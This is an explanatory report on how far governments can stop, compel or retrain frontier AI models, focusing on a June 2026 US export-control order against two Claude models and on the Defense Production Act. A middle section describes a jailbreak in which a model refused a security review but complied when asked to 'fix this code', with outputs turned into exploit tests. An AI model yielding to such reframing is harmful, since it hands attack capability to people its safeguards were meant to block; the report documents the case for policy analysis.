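# How far governments would go to control or shut down advanced AI systems, at home and across borders

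## What it takes to stop or take over an AI system

Governments regulate artificial intelligence mostly through general rules on products, data and safety testing. They can also act on a single system by ordering a company to switch it off, seizing the machines it runs on, demanding a copy, or making the company retrain it. These measures mainly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which a handful of well-funded companies build. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of those models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*.

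How far a government can go depends first on what there is to take hold of, and on who already holds it.

### What there is to control

A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The legal scholar Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference, and it needs chips.

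Training and running AI systems at frontier scale often takes thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre that draws a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that this makes computing hardware easier to detect and withhold than data, algorithms or finished models. The paper also cautions that an owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that an inspector who finds the building still does not know which models run in it.

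The companies that make frontier models often do not own the hardware they use. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both rent nearly all of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI computing capacity it tracks. A government that wants to stop a model from running may therefore have to deal with the cloud company that owns the hardware as well as the model's developer.

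Whoever controls a company's cloud account decides what runs on the machines it rents. The company's staff know how to run, repair and retrain its models, and an order can affect them unintentionally. Rozenshtein notes that an export control on Claude's weights alone would affect few ordinary users but would shut out some of Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the problem that prompted the order. An AI system also has users, around one billion of them in OpenAI's case.

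An AI agent pairs a model with a program that holds passwords and accounts and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. To send an email, for example, the model only produces a request, and the program sends the email. Revoking the program's password will therefore stop that action whatever the model produces. Perez lists six places where somebody could halt a running agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different parties typically control these places, among them the model's maker, the business that deployed the agent, a cloud company and an electricity utility, and none of them can stop the whole system alone.

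### Hosted and open-weight models

The maker of a hosted model keeps the weights from the public and lets users reach the model over the internet. Every request passes through servers that the maker or a business partner runs, so they can refuse a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a model within hours.

The copies of a hosted model need not all be in one place, though. Rozenshtein writes that the weights of a model served this way never leave Anthropic's servers, which fits the company's own service. But Anthropic also sells access through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies each provider's model software into accounts that AWS owns and operates and that the provider cannot enter. Anthropic's developer guide, *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, confirms that Anthropic's staff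 have no access to the machines that run inference. Customers can call Claude from 27 AWS regions in 20 countries, and can keep a request within a single region in Japan, Australia, Sweden, Ireland or the United States. Working copies of Claude therefore probably run in at least five countries, on machines that AWS controls day to day.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can remove the files from its website but cannot shut down the copies on other people's machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that risks from such models spread internationally and irreversibly after release, and that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. Theft can have the same result. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, write that once powerful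 weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very difficult.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The maker, and any cloud company that serves a copy | Everyone who has downloaded them |
| Chips and data centres | Usually a cloud company or the maker's parent company | Whoever runs a copy |
| Cloud accounts | The maker, its cloud partners and business customers | Each person or firm that rents machines |
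| People able to retrain it | The maker's staff | The maker's staff and any skilled outsider |
| Users | Known to the maker or cloud company through their accounts | No central list |

A government facing an open-weight model can act mainly through hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips as the main physical form that AI takes. A state can restrict access to them, although the kinds of chip that AI needs may change. The authorities must first know where the chips are, and even then hardware controls work far better on large data centres than on a small model running on a desktop computer. Barnett and colleagues hope that a monitoring regime could leave consumer computers alone, but they make an exception if sufficiently advanced models have already spread or if dangerous uses need little computing power.

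### Stopping, using and changing a system

A government may want a system stopped. It may also want the system for itself, or want it to behave differently.

A stop order is a government order to suspend, restrict or shut down an AI system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, mentions suspension, shutdown, limits on users' access and computing power, and disabling a single capability. Barnett and colleagues distinguish restrictions on training new models, on inference, and on post-training, the further training that adapts a model after its main training run. If a dangerous model already exists, limiting training comes too late, and the authorities have to restrict inference. Stopping a system does not undo the messages an agent has already sent or the payments it has already made.

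A government can use or change an AI system by issuing a compulsion order, which obliges a company to supply, hand over or alter it. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Rozenshtein sorts by severity the demands that could be made under the act, a Korean War statute that lets the American president direct private industry for national defence. The mildest is priority access to the same service that other customers buy. A more severe demand is for the same model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. The Pentagon probably wanted this in February 2026, when Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Forced retraining goes further because it alters the model itself.

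The line between using an AI system and changing it is open to argument. In Rozenshtein's analysis, the government could argue that Claude without the contract limits is the same product on new terms, since the weights stay the same. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of what it sells. Much of the legal case depends on which description a court accepts, because the statute offers stronger support for redirecting an existing product than for demanding a new one.

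Stopping, using and changing an AI system also have different practical requirements. To stop a hosted model, a government needs control of the servers or the cooperation of whoever runs them. To use the model, it needs either continued service or the weights, along with chips and competent operators. To change the model, it needs skilled staff, who normally work for the maker and can resign. If the model's weights are open, any ministry with enough chips can download them and retrain its own copy without permission, but it cannot stop or change everyone else's copies.

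### Authority, willingness and reach

To stop or take over an AI system, a government needs the legal authority to order it, the willingness to give the order and accept the consequences, and the practical ability to make the order work.

To shut down an AI system, a government needs legal authority, the political will to use it, and a way to enforce its order. In a hypothetical country, the health minister learns that a hosted model called Heron is helping intruders break into hospital networks, and orders it shut down. The servers are a few streets away, but the only relevant statute covers medical devices, so a judge lifts the order that afternoon. Even with a proper statute, the minister could decide not to issue the order if half the country's hospitals used Heron to book appointments and an election were three weeks away. If the minister had the statute and was willing to act, but the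 servers were in a country whose government supported Heron's maker, the company could decline to comply and keep Heron running.

In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration was considering a system of government review for frontier models. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that it lacked the authority to make such review mandatory. Mark and Scher (2025) concluded more broadly in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law before a US agency could require approval for the release of AI models.

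Perez illustrates the role of willingness with an example from aviation. The rules require pilots to abandon a landing and go around if the aircraft comes in too fast or badly aligned. Pilots do so in only about 3% of these unstable approaches, even though they control the aircraft.

Perez also tried to measure why AI systems that do harm are not stopped. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded some 1,400 reported incidents, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that Perez kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it but didn't, the obstacles were mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Judgements about what somebody could have stopped are necessarily uncertain, and the incidents include cases where no government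 tried to act. Still, the split suggests that new laws would help against some systems and do little about others.

### Four legal barriers

Governments' legal authority to stop or take over AI systems is limited partly by design. Weights, chips and data centres are private property, and constitutional democracies generally allow the state to take property only under a law and with compensation. This protection mainly restricts the seizure of hardware or a copy of the weights, because a temporary suspension does not change who owns them.

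Due process requires the state to give notice, reasons and a fair chance to answer when it takes away something a person or company is entitled to. This takes time, and Perez warns that a catastrophe may unfold too quickly for a court or agency to build a record. Mark and Scher see little due process risk for an American licensing scheme with settled procedures. An order that officials improvise at short notice is more open to challenge on these grounds.

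Government control of AI raises free speech questions because software, research and a model's output can all count as expression. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment to the US Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that a ban on publishing AI research would survive only if the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An order to retrain a model would also compel a company to express values it rejects if training choices are editorial choices, an issue Rozenshtein regards as unsettled.

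State sovereignty limits what a government may do outside its borders. Its officials ordinarily need the other state's consent to exercise power there, and the international rule of non-intervention forbids coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. A government can pass an extraterritorial law, one that claims to apply to people, firms or machines abroad, but to enter a data centre in Stockholm, a foreign government would ordinarily have to rely on the Swedish police.

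### The override scale

A government that meets one of these barriers can give up, ask the legislature for a new law, or act anyway. Override is government action that stretches a law beyond its accepted meaning, breaches a settled norm while staying legal, or breaks the law. A four-step scale measures how far such actions depart from ordinary lawful government, which is step one.

1. Acting on clear authority. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, empowers the European Commission to make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it.
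2. Stretching an ambiguous law. American export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of software that stays on a US company's servers, as Rozenshtein observes. An order that treats such use as an export depends on a stretched reading, even if a court might accept it.
3. Breaching a norm while staying legal. A government might take an emergency power that its predecessors kept for wars and disasters, and turn it on one company in the middle of a contract dispute.
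4. Acting against the law. Officials might seize servers with no statute behind them, or keep enforcing an order after a court has struck it down.

Where an action belongs on the scale is a matter of judgement and can change. A court may rule that officials who relied on an ambiguous statute had no authority at all, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. Officials can also apply pressure without ever issuing an order. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observed that the mere availability of a possible power can be enough leverage to get a result without invoking the law.

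A government can also override a law by choosing not to enforce it. The AI Act requires a national authority to restrict or withdraw a non-compliant AI system if the company responsible does not correct the problem. If the authority instead left the system on the market, to protect a domestic company or avoid a quarrel with a foreign government, its opponents would have no order to challenge in court.

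## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce issued an order requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had used export controls, which require government permission before specified goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or persons, to restrict access to an AI model. The controls lasted 18 days and ended before any court had ruled on them.

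### Background to the order

Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in software and chain them into working attacks, so the company offered it only to selected organisations, to use in repairing their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how this programme, Project Glasswing, grew from 12 American firms to about 50. The administration then approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House threatened export controls at that point. The National Security Agency (NSA), the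 US signals intelligence agency, was pressing for them before Fable 5 came out.

Official policy was to keep government review of new models voluntary. On June 2, President Trump issued an executive order that invited companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Officials had 60 days to work out which models the scheme would cover, so the review process did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9.

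The two products share one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites another source close to the company, who said only that the government had known the release date and had not objected.

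### June 11 and 12

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that gets round its safeguards. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up by chance on a White House call about something else, but a source in Cai and Haslett's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (2026) says Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

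On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met to discuss a response. Around noon they asked for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" it did not describe. Administration officials say they had already spent hours that day asking Anthropic to withdraw the new model.

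Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and posed less risk than one that disabled all of Fable's guardrails. The officials had taken Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof". They urged him to pull the model voluntarily, but he did not.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

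The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. Under these rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so blocking foreign internet addresses would have left a British student in Boston with illegal access. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access.

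Lutnick appears to have intended this result. Amodei told him that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

### Partial release and withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff arrived in Washington that weekend. On Sunday, June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible with current methods. The talks had stalled by Tuesday.

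Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had evaluated other companies' models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and who in the administration could decide to restore access.

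On June 26 Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic could again supply it without a licence to its own foreign staff, and to organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could choose who used it.

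Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and users regained Fable 5 the next day. His letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

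In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance national security capabilities, so that it could test the models and their safeguards with help from Anthropic staff. Anthropic also promised computing power for government research and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued existing work. Still, while it had the power to keep Fable offline, the government obtained firmer promises of pre-release testing than the June 2 order had required of anyone.

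### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to control exports of goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally puts an item on a public list, with a classification number and a description.

An "is informed" letter is a faster tool. BIS writes to one company, confidentially if it chooses, to say that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement binds the company at once, and BIS does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and Lutnick used one for two hosted models.

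He cited two provisions, as the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b) lets BIS demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the 2018 act, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

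Neither provision fits the order well. Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that Chinese, Russian or similar military intelligence users would obtain the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to base a worldwide ban on a rule about particular countries. The interim-control provision has a process for interagency consultation and public notice, and the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed it.

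The letter also relied on the deemed-export rule to cover people inside the United States. If somebody in the country releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Texas who gives controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague is treated as having exported them to India. The main legal question in the case was whether a chatbot's reply counts as a "release" under this rule.

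### Whether remote use is an export

Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might have been controlling: the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but ordinary users never receive them.

Commerce could also try to justify the order as a control on the model's outputs. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped a user build such a tool might therefore count as technology, and sending it to a foreigner might count as an export. Most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with hacking, so Commerce would have to defend a total ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to catch the dangerous ones. The order's legality would then depend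 partly on how serious the jailbreak was, which is why Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible and the facts murky.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A user types a prompt and gets a reply, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has yet been revealed. The essay also draws a comparison with object code, the version of a program that a computer executes. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

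The essay uses that comparison to anticipate an argument Commerce might make from distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. The essay argues that if laborious reconstruction does not turn object code into a release, the possibility of distillation should not turn a chat session into one. As for the outputs argument, Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not mention individual answers or identify any controlled items that the answers might help build.

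BIS's own record also counts against the order. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote on June 30. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, but the bill was still pending in Congress at the end of June. The House vote suggests that the chamber did not take this power for granted, though it does not prove that BIS lacked it, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt.

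Commerce had few better options ready. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced its repeal in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions powers extend to some cloud services, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have published a temporary classification with technical thresholds, which would have taken longer but would have applied to every developer, not just Anthropic.

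Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay reach different conclusions, but he too finds it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. The claim that any foreign access to Fable was an export looks weak. A narrower order, aimed at answers that help build cyberweapons, would have had a better chance in court. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and also raised a possible free speech objection. The government's best hope might have been for courts to defer to it. In a law journal article, Cremean (2026) expects courts to uphold agencies' export decisions.

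### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI and crypto czar, gave the government's version. He said a trusted partner had shown that users could get past Fable's guardrails, and he described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Amodei refused. On this view, it hardly matters how little the testers extracted, because they had got past the only thing that kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities.

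Anthropic answered on June 12, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws the model found were minor, already known, and within the ability of other public models to find. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, although the company had reviewed a report that it believed led to the order.

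Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic asked to review that report, described the experiment in a statement that thezvi reproduces. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

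By June 30 Anthropic had also acknowledged that in one case Fable had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but rejects more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

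This evidence suggests that the demonstration itself was not dangerous, but most of it comes from Anthropic and an expert Anthropic chose. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian complained in June that no public information let outsiders decide between the two accounts. The evidence also leaves open whether the same wording could have drawn more out of Fable. thezvi, who sides with Anthropic on the technical question, proposes testing this directly by giving people real, unpatched code with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot, and seeing whether Fable helps them.

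### The charge of political motive

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers thought the order had more to do with punishing Anthropic than with security. The administration had blacklisted the company a few months earlier in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), an unnamed official complained to Axios that the company had enlisted a "radical Democrat", meaning Moussouris. The government also did not apply the controls to other companies' models that, on Anthropic's evidence, could do exactly what Fable had done.

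According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and senior officials called the controls a last resort after hours of requests. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers because the government had asked it to, which partly supports the official's account. Anthropic, however, had received a letter threatening criminal penalties.

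The NSA's earlier campaign for export controls can support either side. It shows that the security worry predated the jailbreak, but it also suggests that some officials already wanted controls and that Amazon's report gave them an opportunity to impose them. One security researcher quoted by Kahn thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Officials may well have believed in the threat and also been less patient with Anthropic than they would have been with a company they liked.

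### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic complied under protest and did not challenge the order in court. thezvi argues that the company would plausibly have won, but that suing would have ended most hope of a settlement and might have looked like a declaration of war on the White House.

One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The American company makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, was building Fable 5 into its products, and employed developers in Canada. On June 23 it filed *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington and asked the judge to vacate the order. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the company argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. Legion also argued that Fable's outputs were informational materials.

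Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane confirm this in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court never decided whether remote use of a model is an export.

### Where the order falls on the override scale

The order belongs at step two of the scale, because Commerce used an existing statute and a recognised procedure but stretched both to cover remote access. It could also fit step three, which covers legal acts that breach a norm. The president had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days earlier, and Lutnick's reply to Amodei suggests that Lutnick was using a power over exports to take a product away from Americans. A win for Legion would have meant that the order was unlawful from the start.

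The episode shows that the US government can get a widely used frontier model switched off in an evening. The cut-off came about nine hours after the 1 p.m. demand and less than five hours after the letter. Commerce needed no new law, judge's approval or published finding.

The order depended on Anthropic's cooperation, however, because Anthropic's own staff withdrew the models. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, faced criminal penalties and had good reason to expect that it could negotiate a way out. If it had kept Fable running on American servers and argued that replies to a prompt are not exports, the government would have had to prosecute the company or ask a judge to enforce the order. The court would then have had to take up the question that Legion's case left undecided.

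## Forcing a company to hand over or change a model

The June order made Anthropic stop supplying a model. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 to make the company supply Claude for uses that its contract ruled out.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I of the act lets officials attach a priority rating to a government order. The supplier must accept the order and fill it before its other work. It must also put the rating on whatever it buys for the job, so if the order is for aircraft, the supplier's order for rivets gets priority too. The Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year, and few lead to disputes.

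Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities by deciding who gets them and on what conditions. Officials rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Presidents have otherwise barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, according to research by James Baker that Rozenshtein cites, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

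According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president may use Title I of the Defense Production Act only after finding that a material is "scarce and critical" and that the military cannot get enough of it without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. But the statute itself requires this finding only for control over a material's general distribution, so an order to a single AI company might not need one.

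Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied it would be in contempt. The fine is too small to deter a frontier AI company, but the threat of prison might deter its executives. Export-control violations carry heavier penalties, with fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

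Title I of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. In December 2025 Congress extended the act to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap budget bill moved the date to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that it became law in September. A separate House bill, which left committee on a 41–0 vote, would renew the act for five years but limit Title I to formally declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents declare national emergencies readily, and dozens are usually in force, so this limit might not restrain a determined president.

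### Three demands on an AI company

The government could most easily defend in court a demand that a company serve the military first. If Anthropic's servers were full, a rated order would put the Pentagon's requests ahead of everyone else's. Agencies already use rated orders to buy software and IT services, and Rozenshtein regards the authority as well established. Such an order would have gained the Pentagon very little in February, because the military already had Claude and objected only to the terms.

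A demand to drop the contractual limits is harder to defend. Under the DPA regulations, a company may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have cited both grounds, but the Commerce Department can override them, so the company would have needed an argument from the statute itself. Agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security hold that the DPA can make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. Baker argues that the statute does not grant this power, because Congress would have had to state so large a power clearly and did not.

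The government's best reply relies on the allocation clause, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favours the government. The order would belong at step two of the override scale because it would rest on a stretched reading of an ambiguous law.

Even if the Pentagon had won that argument, Claude might still have refused some of its requests, because Anthropic trains it to decline certain tasks whatever the contract permits. To remove those refusals, the government would have to demand retraining. The act offers some support for such a demand, since its definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model on new terms, and the demand would also raise the unsettled free speech question.

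The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly authorises the government to compel companies. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would have a better chance than the FBI had, but he still expects courts to hesitate before forcing a company to build something that conflicts with its own product.

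Even a lawful retraining order would depend on the company's engineers to carry it out. The Defense Production Act binds companies, and the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, would make it very hard to stop an engineer from resigning. Officials would also struggle to tell whether a reluctant team had done the job badly on purpose.

### The February 2026 ultimatum

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. The Pentagon had signed a contract with Anthropic that forbade using its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic was willing to change its other terms but not those two. On February 24 Hegseth called in Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, with the Pentagon's top lawyer present, and gave the company until Friday evening to yield (5:01 p.m., according to Fortune, 2026).

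Hegseth threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to invoke the DPA, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Reports differ on what a DPA order would have required. A senior defence official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the military's needs, without any safeguards. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cites sources who described a plan to use the software whether or not the company agreed. That version might have required little new work from Anthropic, since Claude already ran on classified systems through a partnership with the software company Palantir.

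Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon never issued the order. Instead, it blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. Its reasons for dropping the DPA can only be inferred, but three things probably counted against using it. One was that the two threats contradicted each other. A DPA order would have implied that national defence depended on Claude, while a blacklisting implied that Claude was too risky for the supply chain. If the government had done both, Anthropic's lawyers could have used the contradiction against it.

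The Pentagon could also expect a fast lawsuit. Rozenshtein and Charlie Bullock thought Anthropic would comply under protest and seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. A defence official told Axios before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now", but the military had begun to arrange substitutes. xAI had recently agreed to put its Grok model on classified systems, and the Pentagon was in talks with OpenAI and Google. Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) describes Anthropic as the last of its peers not to supply a new internal military network.

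The threat failed because Anthropic preferred losing the business to changing the terms. A company with more at stake might have given in. Nine months later, in November 2026, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other officials had considered using the DPA as leverage again, this time to make Nvidia's board reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes that the act gives the president no say over a private company's personnel. An unnamed official said the act could instead force Nvidia to move production to military projects, which would have cut its profits. In *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026), a Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened". Huang did return, and President Trump said he had "convinced"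 the board.

If the Post's account is right, officials planned to use a power over production to get a result they could not legally order. That would be step three on the scale even if every order they threatened was legal.

### Outright seizure

A president who could not get what he wanted from a supplier might try to take the company over. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Truman cited no statute authorising the seizure. He argued that his general powers as chief executive and commander in chief allowed it.

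The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman by six votes to three on June 2, 1952, 55 days after he seized the steel mills. Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes in 1947 and had rejected it. The Defense Production Act (DPA) then contained a procedure for requisitioning property, but the government called it too cumbersome for the crisis and did not use it. The mills went back to their owners, and the workers went on strike for seven weeks.

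Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the standard test of presidential power. Jackson described three situations:

- The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation. His power is then at its greatest.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
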